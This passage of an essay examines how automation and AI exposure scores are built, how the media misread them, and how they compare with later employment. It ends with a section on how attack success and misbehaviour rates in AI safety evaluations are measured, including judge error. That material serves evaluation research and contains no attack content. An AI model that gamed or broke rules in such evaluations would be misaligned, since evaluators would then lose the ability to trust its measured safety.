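Much of the difference between the lower figures and Frey and Osborne's estimate could come from the cut-off rather than from jobs being safer. For example, if half of all jobs score 0.95 and half score 0.05, a new model using survey answers only loosely related to these scores might predict 0.65 for the first half and 0.35 for the second. The average is still 0.5, but the share of jobs above 0.7 falls from 50 per cent to zero. Something like this happened in the real data. Arntz and colleagues report that the two humps in the distribution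 moved towards less extreme values, and Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in the 14 per cent study has a score of 48 per cent. A further 32 per cent of jobs in that study score between 50 and 70 per cent, just below the cut-off.

The scores could have moved towards the middle because tasks vary within occupations, as Arntz and colleagues believe, or because the survey is too coarse to tell occupations apart. Coelli and Borland favour the second explanation for the 9 per cent estimate, since the American data distinguish only 39 groups of occupations. Osborne and Frey also doubt that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough to matter. They argue that even where it does, firms can simplify the tasks to suit the machine, much as farms with different soil and weather all adopted the tractor.

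More recent evidence gives Arntz and colleagues some support. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) used answers from more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries and found a large spread of automation risk within occupations. The average standard deviation was 0.167 with broad occupation codes and 0.169 in the countries with detailed ones, so finer codes did not make the variation disappear. Some of the spread may still come from errors in people's answers. Their average "automation risk" of 46 per cent measures something different from the original 47 per cent estimate. It is a weighted share of each worker's tasks, with weights taken from Frey and Osborne and no cut-off.

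Osborne and Frey made a stronger objection to the 9 per cent study's use of personal characteristics. Under that model, a female taxi driver with a doctorate is less likely to lose her work to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Education and income correlate with low scores, but they are poor predictors of whether a machine can drive the taxi. The 14 per cent study leaves out demographic variables, and Osborne and Frey instead criticised its linear model. They argued that the only reasonable way to choose between that model and their own was to see which better predicted held-out labels, and that their non-linear classifier was substantially more accurate by AUC.

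That is a good argument for their ranking of occupations, at least among the clear cases, but it cannot settle whether the share is 14 or 47 per cent. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the share above 0.7 could fall to zero without changing the AUC. Choosing between the two shares would require checking how often occupations with a given score turn out to be automatable. Held-out labels can show only how often the labellers judged them automatable.

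The lower figures, like the higher one, were soon treated as forecasts of job losses. In April 2018, IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* presented the 14 per cent study as showing that fewer people were "likely to lose their jobs". Two years earlier, Arntz and colleagues had warned that a share of jobs at risk is not a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

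A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, replaced the 70 labels with AI experts' ratings of how far machines could replicate about 100 separate skills and abilities. The researchers linked these ratings to the requirements of each occupation in O*NET. The experts did not have to give a single yes or no for a whole occupation, but the results still depend on their opinion of what machines can do.

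## Job exposure scores assigned by language models

Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations, nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many recent studies of AI and work start instead from the *exposure scores* in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). These scores measure how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do or is used for. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

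### Grading the tasks

The O*NET database lists 19,265 tasks across American occupations. Under the 2023 rubric, a task is exposed if a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. A task is graded E1 if the model alone would save that much time, E2 if the saving would require extra software that could be built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators would find it easy to interpret.

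Both people and an early version of GPT-4 did the grading. The human graders were the researchers and annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than they knew most of the jobs. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to human ones. They warn against treating either set of grades as the truth.

The human and GPT-4 grades matched on whether a task was E1 in 80.8 per cent of cases. Unrelated grades would have matched about 75 per cent of the time, because people gave E1 to only about 15 per cent of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14 per cent. The correlation was only 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted as one grade. Their grades therefore agreed fairly well on whether language models could ever save the required amount of time, but poorly on whether a chatbot was enough. When the researchers reworded GPT-4's rubric,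 about a quarter of its grades changed.

### One occupation's score

To score an occupation, the researchers count E1 as 1, E2 as a half and E0 as 0, and take a weighted average. With $g_k$ for the value of task $k$'s grade and $w_k$ for its weight,

$$\beta = \sum_k w_k\, g_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Tasks that O*NET lists as "core" get twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. An invented records officer has three core tasks and two supplemental ones:

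| Task | Weight | Grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to written requests | 2/8 | E1 | 0.250 |
| Find and summarise case files | 2/8 | E2 | 0.125 |
| Interview visitors at the counter | 2/8 | E0 | 0 |
| Translate standard letters | 1/8 | E1 | 0.125 |
| Move boxes into storage | 1/8 | E0 | 0 |

The records officer's score of 0.5 is a weighted share of tasks, with E2 tasks counting half. It would be the same if the graders were completely certain of every grade, and it doesn't mean that a records officer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the job. Even an occupation that scores 1 could need people for up to half of the original hours.

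The score also does not measure the hours saved. If drafting and translating take six hours of a 40-hour week, halving that time saves three hours, or 7.5 per cent of the week. An occupation in which every task is E2 also scores 0.5, even though a chatbot alone would not halve the time any of those tasks takes.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. With the human grades, the second figure falls to 3 per cent if only E1 counts and rises to 49 per cent if E2 counts in full. (The abstract also contains a 47 per cent, but this is the lower estimate of the share of tasks that models and added software could speed up. It has no connection with Frey and Osborne's share of jobs.)

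The paper says that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and declines to predict when anyone will develop or adopt the technology. Its abstract says more loosely that workers "may see" half of their tasks "impacted".

### A different model, a different score

Grading by language model is cheap to repeat. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the same rubric to the same tasks with three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, puts the range at 14 to 51 per cent of the average job's tasks. Single occupations can vary even more. Economists scored 10 per cent with GPT-4, just over 50 per cent with GPT-5 and 80 per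 cent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

Some of the increase could reflect real progress, because newer models are describing more capable AI systems. But Google's Gemini 2.5 is much newer than GPT-4, and its average was below 15 per cent. The models seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores.

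Accounts of the study also disagree about what the 14 and 51 per cent measure. Northwestern University describes them as shares of tasks, which fits the paper's phrase "mean exposure", and gives a separate range of 3 to 51 per cent for the share of occupations at "high risk". In the IZA World of Labor opinion piece *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself describes them as shares of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Financial Times reports nearly the same range as the share of "at-risk jobs". A share of tasks is thus reported as a share of jobs in danger, even in articles that warn readers not to trust such numbers too much.

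Language models do not always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (May 2026) used a different rubric, which includes a screen for physical tasks. It reports average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 from three newer models, with correlations of about 0.97 between them. A clearer rubric may therefore remove much of the spread. But agreement would not show that the scores are right, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake, as Frey and Osborne's labellers could.

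A single model can give the same task different grades because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) raised the temperature from 0 to 1, kept everything else the same, and found that more than 20 per cent of the grades changed. When they gave the models relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with facts about each workplace, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6 per cent of the grades.

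This makes the grades more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because a model that reads the same over-optimistic article each time can repeat the same wrong answer. When evidence changed a grade, human and automatic judges preferred the new grade in more than 72 per cent of cases. This gives some support for using evidence, but the same researchers later declined to rely on their own comparisons of this kind because they had hand-picked the tasks.

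### Counting software that nobody has built

A later index by the same team shows how much the results depend on giving E2 tasks half credit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), seven models graded 18,796 tasks under an updated rubric, which assumes an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. The researchers state that the resulting score is not a probability of automation. They then recalculated how many Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5, varying the credit for E2 tasks from none to full.

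| Credit for an E2 task | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4's 2023 grades | Workers above 0.5, 2026 grades with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 grades, the number of workers counted as "exposed" can vary by a factor of 13 without any change in what AI can do. For example, the hypothetical records officers score exactly 0.5 at a credit of 0.5, which leaves them outside the exposed group, but raising the credit to 0.75 increases their score to 0.56 and puts them in it.

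Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit an index should give to software that doesn't exist yet, because that depends on what the index is for. This seems correct. Someone allocating training grants for next year has little reason to count such software, while someone planning university courses for the 2030s has more reason to.

The 2026 grades are less sensitive to this choice because the new models gave E2 or the related grade for image tools to only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4. Without evidence and more detailed instructions, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 at the usual half credit, 30 million more than with them.

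### Scores from actual use

Some researchers look at what people already use AI for. In a report for Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined records of Claude's use with the 2023 grades. A task gets a positive score only if the records contain at least 100 uses and its 2023 grade was E1 or E2. If it passes both tests, its score is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (\text{share of uses in which Claude does the work itself})$$

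The score for an occupation is an average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's own estimates of how long each one takes.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) interprets the task score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025. The formula doesn't support that interpretation. Suppose millions of people do a task and Claude receives 100 requests for advice about it. The score would be 0.5, although people did nearly all of the work without Claude. The score also depends on the older grades, since a task that GPT-4 graded E0 gets zero however often people use Claude for it.

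Usage data can provide a partial check on the grades. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 graded E1 or E2 in 2023 and tested how well the grades separate those with recorded Claude use from those without. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, while the versions of their own index reached 0.64 to 0.67. Low recorded use is ambiguous, however, because some workers, such as lawyers, may rely on specialised products that don't appear in Claude's records. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a companion paper by Yin and Burhan Ogut, examines how results change with the choice of platform.

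*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how a nationally representative sample of American workers used AI, so its results don't rely on one company's customers. Exposure scores explained "some, but far from all" of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks. In most occupations where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. We therefore can't infer from an occupation's score whether a particular worker uses AI, let alone whether AI will replace them.

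### Microsoft's forty jobs

Researchers at Microsoft built another usage-based measure, the "AI applicability score". Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what Copilot did. For each side, the score of occupation $i$ is

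$$a_i = \sum_j [f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

where $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of use and the square bracket, as before, leaves out anything below the cut-off, here 0.05 per cent. The completion rate $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task, and $s_j$ is the share in which it showed that it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight $w_{ij}$ reflects the activity's importance to the occupation. The final score is the average of the two sides.

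Suppose writing has a weight of 0.5 in an occupation, answering enquiries 0.3 and lifting 0.2. Copilot completes 90 per cent of writing tasks and shows moderate scope in 60 per cent. For enquiries, the figures are 80 and 50 per cent. Nobody uses Copilot for lifting. The score on that side is 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.39. If answering enquiries fell from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent of Copilot use, it would no longer count towards the score, which would drop to 0.27 even though Copilot would be just as good at answering them.

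The researchers chose the 0.05 per cent threshold to spread occupations out, so that few would have all or none of their activities included. They advise readers to compare occupations rather than read much into the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the threshold.

Fortune published the ranking as a list of the 40 "most affected" occupations in July 2025 and reran a version of the story in April 2026. Fore (2026), in *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI*, said that professionals considered these jobs "most at risk". Interpreters, historians and passenger attendants were at the top. Fore also described political scientists, journalists and management analysts as having "high chances of getting upended by AI soon", although the scores do not estimate the probability or timing of such disruption. The article did include Microsoft's caveat that a high score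 doesn't mean AI will replace a job, and quoted Tomlinson saying the research does not show that AI can fully perform any single occupation.

The researchers responded in a post on Microsoft's website, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which says that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that it explicitly cautioned against being used that way. The post adds that the scores don't measure AI's ability to perform an occupation, and that it is very hard to tell work conversations from leisure ones.

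The paper's subtitle has also changed, from "Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI" to "Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations". The current version gives the example of cash machines, which took over one of bank tellers' main tasks. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

### How the limits get lost

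The 2023 scores are much more widely used than Microsoft's. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces them through a sample of later studies by universities, companies and governments, and finds that policy work often uses them without the limits stated in the original paper. The scores are based on the language models of early 2023, American job descriptions, and work that can be split into separate tasks. These limits add up when an analyst uses the scores to predict which workers in another country will need help several years later.

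One study on their map doesn't use the scores itself but cites two others that do, so a reader would have to follow the references back to find the scores' original limits. Analysts outside the United States also have to translate American occupation codes into their own. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) avoids some of this by having language models grade the tasks in a British survey, then combining the grades with workers' reports of what they do.

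Lund and colleagues say that the scores will always be "signals, not forecasts", yet they write that the estimate "predicts" the 80 per cent figure. Their summary defines exposure as the share of tasks a model "can assist with", and they mention only later that the model must halve the time a task takes. Small changes in wording like these are easy to make, but each one makes it harder for the next reader to tell what the number measures.

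### Deciding where to look

The main argument for using exposure scores is that they are available early. Cohere (2026), the AI company where Lund works, points out in its summary of the paper that new technologies can take years to show up clearly in employment and wage statistics. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes the scores as conjecture, but says they can still help governments target support while detailed data on workers' use of AI are missing. Yin would also keep using the scores, and recommends reporting a range from several methods.

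The scores also put hundreds of occupations on one scale, and different methods often produce similar rankings. Microsoft's scores come from conversations and the 2023 scores from graders' opinions, yet the two sets correlate at 0.73. Mouchel and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between the 2023 scores and a version of their index adjusted to Claude's use. However, Northwestern University says that the rankings from Yin's models "barely correlate". This may be because her headline figures seem to count only direct exposure. When Mouchel and colleagues gave E2 no credit, their correlation fell to 0.54.

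Much of the agreement between the new exposure scores and the 2023 ones comes from separating physical work from the rest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports a correlation of about 0.91 between the two sets, which falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are left out. The scores therefore distinguish office work from building work much better than they rank office jobs against each other.

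Exposure scores can be enough for choosing what to study. Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 scores to decide which occupations to track in a 2025 study of chatbot adoption across Danish firms, according to Lund and colleagues. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compares exposure with working conditions to help researchers find contrasting workplaces, and notes that neither of the study's two main exposure measures records deployment or job loss. A training agency could similarly use the scores to decide to interview paralegals before roofers, but it would need better evidence, such as a survey of actual use, before giving paralegals priority over accountants.

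## Job scores compared with later employment

Statistical agencies count how many people work in each occupation, so anyone can compare a job score with what happened to the occupation afterwards. The result can depend on whether the comparison uses total employment or the number of workers who lost their jobs. Employment can fall without any dismissals if firms stop replacing people who leave, and it can rise while some workers lose their jobs to newcomers with different skills.

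### Growth in the "high-risk" occupations

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the change in employment between 2013, when the scores first appeared, and 2018, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 701 of the 702 occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations, those scoring at least 0.7, and by 10.9 per cent in the rest. A gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

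The full range of scores gives a clearer pattern. With larger occupations counting for more, the line that best fits the data is

$$\text{growth (per cent)} = 13.0 - 6.6 \times \text{score}$$

On this line, an occupation scoring 0.1 grows by about 12 per cent and one scoring 0.9 by about 7 per cent. The slope is unlikely to be due to chance, and its direction is what one would expect if the scores measured automation. But the scores account for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations. The number of personal care aides, whom the classifier put in the high-risk group, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

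Economists already sorted jobs more simply, by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. Between 2013 and 2018, routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 per cent, while the other three groups each grew by 11 or 12 per cent. The scores overlap heavily with this classification, since 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment is in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive employment. When Coelli and Borland accounted for the four groups, the slope on the scores shrank from −6.6 to −2.7, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from chance) of 2.9.

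They concluded that the scores do not "add value" for forecasting. That fairly summarizes the estimate, but the data are also compatible with a slope as steep as −8, so the scores could still make a modest contribution. Starting the comparison in 2010 doesn't strengthen the case for the scores, because the slope over those eight years is slightly positive after allowing for routine work.

One part of Frey and Osborne's theory matched later employment better than their scores did. Occupations that needed little dexterity or work in cramped spaces grew 6.3 percentage points less than those in the middle third, as one would expect if dexterous or cramped work is hard to automate. The classifier had tended to give dexterous jobs higher automation scores. But the evidence for the theory is weak, because the jobs needing the most dexterity did not grow faster than the middle third.

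### The pandemic years

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, examines employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. It uses Microsoft's lists of the 40 occupations with the highest AI applicability scores and the 40 with the lowest. The researchers matched 70 of these 80 occupations to Frey and Osborne's scores.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average score | Average change in employment | Share of occupations that shrank |
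|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 0.89 | −3% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | 0.57 | −6% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | 0.06 | +8% | 50% |

If the scores were the chance that an occupation would shrink over these five years, the figures in the last column would be near 89, 57 and 6 per cent. The mismatch shows how wrong a reader would be to use the scores that way. It does not prove that a forecast failed, because Frey and Osborne did not define the scores as the chance of shrinking over this period.

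The averages are also sensitive to single occupations, because each occupation counts equally, whatever its size. The high-risk group contains both the largest fall in employment, 51 per cent for telemarketers, and the largest rise, 131 per cent for people working as models. Without that last occupation, the group's average change would be about −6 per cent, the same as in the moderate group. Wages are also hard to interpret. Before adjusting for inflation, they rose by 26 per cent in the high-risk group, 21 per cent in the moderate group and 22 per cent in the low-risk group.

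Total employment rose by 4 per cent in the occupations with Microsoft's highest applicability scores and fell by about 1 per cent in those with the lowest, the opposite of what simple displacement would produce. But the low-scoring occupations, which include a lot of manual and in-person work, lost 9.5 per cent of their jobs in 2020 alone, so much of the difference may be an after-effect of the pandemic. The comparison also doesn't test a forecast, because Microsoft calculated the scores from conversations held in 2024, the last year of the period.

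Broady and colleagues suggest treating such scores as indicators of "occupational restructuring" instead of forecasts of decline. Their data give little direct support for this, since job and wage totals don't show whether the tasks within a job have changed.

### Can employment figures refute the scores?

Frey and Osborne claimed only that machines could do certain jobs, not that employers would use them by a given date. An occupation can therefore grow without contradicting them, for instance if demand for the work rises faster than machines replace people. A shrinking occupation doesn't confirm the scores either, since telemarketing could have lost half its jobs to call-blocking or offshoring.

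This is a sound defence of the technical claim. Coelli and Borland accept it, so they set the scores a much easier test than matching the actual changes in employment. If technology is a key driver of employment, and the scores correctly represent how automation differs between occupations, the scores should at least partly explain which occupations grow faster than others.

A poor result on this test could mean that the scores are wrong, that technology had little influence on employment, or that five years is too short. The routine categories did separate growing occupations from stagnant ones over the same five years, which weakens the last two explanations. Something connected with routine work was already showing up in the data, but it may have been ordinary office software. Frey and Osborne were also concerned with newer machines such as self-driving vehicles, which hardly any firms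 were using by 2018.

Employment data can therefore show whether the scores rank occupations usefully over a particular period, and whether they do so better than a simpler method. Up to 2018, the ranking was slightly informative, and any improvement over the simpler method was too small to detect.

Calibration is harder to test, because someone first has to name an event and a deadline. Even the BBC's version, which had a two-decade deadline, described only what "could" happen, and employment statistics don't record that. A claim that employment in an occupation will halve by 2035 would be testable. In the Chicago sample, telemarketing was the only one of the 36 high-risk occupations to lose half its jobs in five years.

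Testing the technical claim itself requires trying to do the work with machines. Lund and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real assignments from remote workers that AI agents complete acceptably. The agents completed 2.5 per cent when the index was published in 2025, and researchers can repeat the test as agents improve. Frey and Osborne's hand labels could have been checked in a similar way at the time, because the labellers were asked about "state-of-the-art" equipment.

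However, if no employment record could count against the scores, as this defence implies, then employment records could not support them either, and a government would have no grounds for using the scores to predict which workers will need help. Anyone who uses them this way is making a claim about employment, which employment data can test.

### Fitting the scores to unemployment

A more direct way to obtain a risk is to train a model on the event itself. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used records from every American state's unemployment insurance office between 2010 and 2020. For each broad occupation group, state and month, they calculated

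$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{\text{people receiving benefits}}{\text{people receiving benefits} + \text{people employed}}$$

Unemployment risk does not always fall as an occupation's share of employment grows. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, for example, the two rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.86). Across all groups and states, the correlation was only −0.13. Looking only at employment can therefore miss people who lose their jobs in a growing occupation.

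Frank and colleagues then tested a dozen measures of exposure to computers, robots and AI. The measures agreed poorly with each other, and one based on software patents was negatively correlated with a measure of how much an occupation uses computers. Each measure alone was also a weak predictor of unemployment risk. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1 per cent of the variation, and the best single measure, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 per cent. The Arntz measure's better result may have little to do with automation, since the measure also reflects workers' education, sex and income, which are related to unemployment anyway.

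The exposure measures did much better in combination, explaining 29.8 per cent of the variation. The researchers combined them using LASSO regression, which chooses a weight for each measure and can drop an unhelpful one by setting its weight to zero. A baseline model with education, skills, state, year and month explained 57.4 per cent, and adding the exposure measures raised this to 75.5 per cent.

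The result can more accurately be called a "risk" than Frey and Osborne's scores can, because it refers to a defined event (receiving unemployment benefits), population (workers in an occupation group and state) and period (a month). The model was trained on recorded claims instead of experts' answers, and anyone can check its calibration against further claims.

The unemployment risk figure includes people who lost work for any reason, not only because of AI, and it counts everyone receiving benefits in a month, not only those who have just lost a job. The count is about the same whether 100 people lose their jobs each month and claim for one month or 10 people lose theirs each month and claim for ten. The 29.8 per cent is the share of the differences in unemployment risk that the measures can account for, not the share of unemployment caused by AI.

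The weights should not be read as causal effects. In the full model, a higher score from Frey and Osborne goes with lower unemployment risk once the other measures are taken into account, while a higher score from Arntz and colleagues goes with higher risk. The language-model exposure scores of 2023 also have a small negative weight, but the unemployment they help to predict happened between 2010 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so these scores must reflect some other feature of the occupations.

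Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causality, yet they interpret the improvement over the baseline as evidence that "indeed technology contributes to workers' unemployment risk". The design does not support that conclusion, because the American classification has only 22 broad groups and a dozen adjustable weights can capture much of the difference between them. Construction workers may claim benefits more often than teachers because of the weather and the building cycle, and a weighted mix of exposure measures could reproduce that difference even if technology had no effect on it.

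This kind of confounding matters less to a forecaster if the pattern lasts. A model that predicts more unemployment among construction workers can be useful even if its explanation is wrong. But its forecasts may fail when the pattern changes. Suppose a model fitted in calm years predicts that 3 per cent of clerks and 1 per cent of nurses will be receiving benefits. If a recession triples both rates, the ranking is still right but the probabilities are far too low. If the next shock closes hospitals' outpatient clinics and sends clerks to work from home, even the ranking may be wrong. A similar change appears in the data, where computer use became a steadily better predictor of higher unemployment risk before 2016 but predicted lower risk by 2020, when many people were working from home.

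The researchers tested their model on data left out of the fitting by dividing the records into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. If the parts were random, the data used for fitting would usually have included the same occupation group in the same state a month earlier or later. Fitting the model on the years up to 2017 and predicting 2018 and 2019 would be a harder test. A real forecast also could not achieve the 75.5 per cent figure, because the model includes an adjustment for each year that nobody can calculate until that year's data arrive.

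### Young workers after ChatGPT

More recent studies examine changes in employment since language models came into wide use. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, asked language models what percentage of each O*NET task AI could perform at five stages of its development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to autonomous agents. This gave each of 513 occupations an exposure score at each stage. They compared increases in these scores with changes in employment recorded in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate.

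The first version, from July 2025, compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25 and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours where exposure had risen most. Lund and colleagues wrote that a 10-point larger increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of roughly 5.6 to 8.5 per cent, and called this some of the first evidence that exposure predicts real outcomes. Dominski and Lee warned that the survey was not designed to represent individual occupations and that their standard errors might be too small.

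A 2026 version, with data up to the middle of that year, no longer finds a clear effect on total employment. Where an occupation's exposure rose by one standard deviation more than others' (a typical gap between occupations), its employment fell by an estimated 1.9 per cent relative to theirs, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The unemployment rate didn't detectably change. In the same units, the 2025 estimates would be falls of roughly 3.5 to 5.3 per cent, but the comparison is inexact because the scores and the method also changed.

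Among workers under 30, the fall was much larger, about 8 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. For example, two otherwise similar occupations might each have started with 100,000 young workers, with exposure then rising by one standard deviation more in one than in the other. If the less exposed occupation kept its 100,000, the more exposed one would have fallen to about 92,000. The decline was mainly in office and administrative work, especially customer service. Unemployment among young people in these occupations didn't rise, so the most likely explanation is that employers hired fewer of them, which is not what a headline about the "risk of losing your job" would describe.

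This comparison also tests the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* against later employment. The models that produced the newer scores did so in 2026 and might have been influenced by what had already happened, so Dominski and Lee repeated the analysis with the older scores, which GPT-4 had assigned in March 2023. With these, the fall in employment among young workers was about 10 per cent per standard deviation. The older scores' ranking of occupations was therefore informative about the next three years, at least for young workers.

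Other changes, most clearly the pandemic, could still explain part of the pattern. Comparisons that start in 2020 or 2021 also show employment among young people falling in exposed occupations relative to others, but Dominski and Lee don't attribute this to AI. Young people in less exposed jobs, such as in-person services, had lost far more work early in the pandemic, and their recovery made the exposed occupations look relatively worse. As a check, the researchers compared late 2021 to late 2022, before generative AI could have had much effect, with the same quarters three years earlier. The estimate was −0.7 per cent, close to zero.

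Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners for them because training someone remotely is harder. Dominski and Lee report that another 2026 study, by Lambert and Schindler, found that the apparent effect of AI fell to about zero after adjusting for remote work. In Dominski and Lee's own data, at least half of the decline among young workers remained after adjustment, but with some of the adjustments the remaining decline was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

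Measuring which firms have actually adopted AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) points out that adoption is likely to be related to whatever else is happening to wages and employment at the time. A firm might buy AI tools because it is already cutting costs, and its job losses would then look like an effect of the tools. The paper uses potential exposure to avoid this, but that measure doesn't show who uses the technology.

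The estimated decline among young workers has also grown, from 3–5 per cent per standard deviation in comparisons ending in 2025 to about 8 per cent in those ending in the first half of 2026. An analyst who used the earlier estimates as a forecast would have been right about which occupations were hiring fewer young people, but would have underestimated the decline by more than a third.

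## Attack and misbehaviour rates in AI evaluations

AI safety evaluations count what a model did, so their percentages are closer to ordinary frequencies than job exposure scores, which come from opinions or records of use. But the evaluators chose the situations they tested, often because they expected trouble there.

### How evaluators arrive at a percentage

An evaluation starts with a set of scenarios, such as 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, or 100 office tasks that each give it a chance to break a rule. The evaluators run the model on every scenario, sometimes more than once because its answers vary from run to run. A *judge* then decides whether each run counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. The evaluators then combine the verdicts into one percentage.

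Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what such a percentage estimates. They treat an attack success rate much as a statistician treats the survival rate in a clinical trial. The rate describes the attempts that somebody made, but people use it as an estimate of a wider quantity, the "attack success probability". This quantity has a definite value only once someone has specified a distribution of requests $\mathcal{D}$, a criterion for success $s$ and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ of the test. In slightly simplified notation,

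$$\alpha = \Pr\big[\,s(r, x) = 1\,\big], \qquad x \sim \mathcal{D}$$

where $x$ is a request and $r$ is the model's response to it under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. The distribution determines which harmful requests matter and how much weight each kind gets. The criterion is the verdict that an ideal expert would reach, for example on whether a response breaks the company's policy. The conditions include the model's settings and the resources available to the attacker. In practice, evaluators have a finite list of requests instead of the distribution and a fallible judge instead of the ideal expert.

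Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are worth comparing if the underlying quantities are comparable and the rates measure them validly. They find that studies of attacks on AI often compare mismatched quantities, much like a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not make such a trial acceptable. A criterion can also be precise without measuring safety, such as whether a response contains the word "hibiscus".

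The harmful requests used to test an AI model need not resemble what users send, whereas the patients in a drug trial are supposed to resemble the people who will later take the drug. If 40 per cent of the requests on a list succeed, that is evidence of how often similar requests would succeed. Estimating the probability of a real-world event would also require knowing how often people make such requests and what they do with the answers.

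### Errors by the judge

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs. The judge catches 90 per cent of these cases but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless runs. With $m$ for the true rate, $t$ for the share of real cases that the judge catches and $u$ for the share of harmless runs that it flags,

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,m + u\,(1-m)$$

which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.9 per cent. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged runs are harmless. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they do with sepsis alerts.

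The same judge would understate a high rate. For a model that misbehaves in half of all runs, the measured rate would be 46 per cent, so a fiftyfold difference between the two models would look like a sixteenfold one. Evaluators who have checked enough runs by hand to estimate $t$ and $u$ can correct for this by calculating

$$m = \frac{\text{measured rate} - u}{t - u}$$

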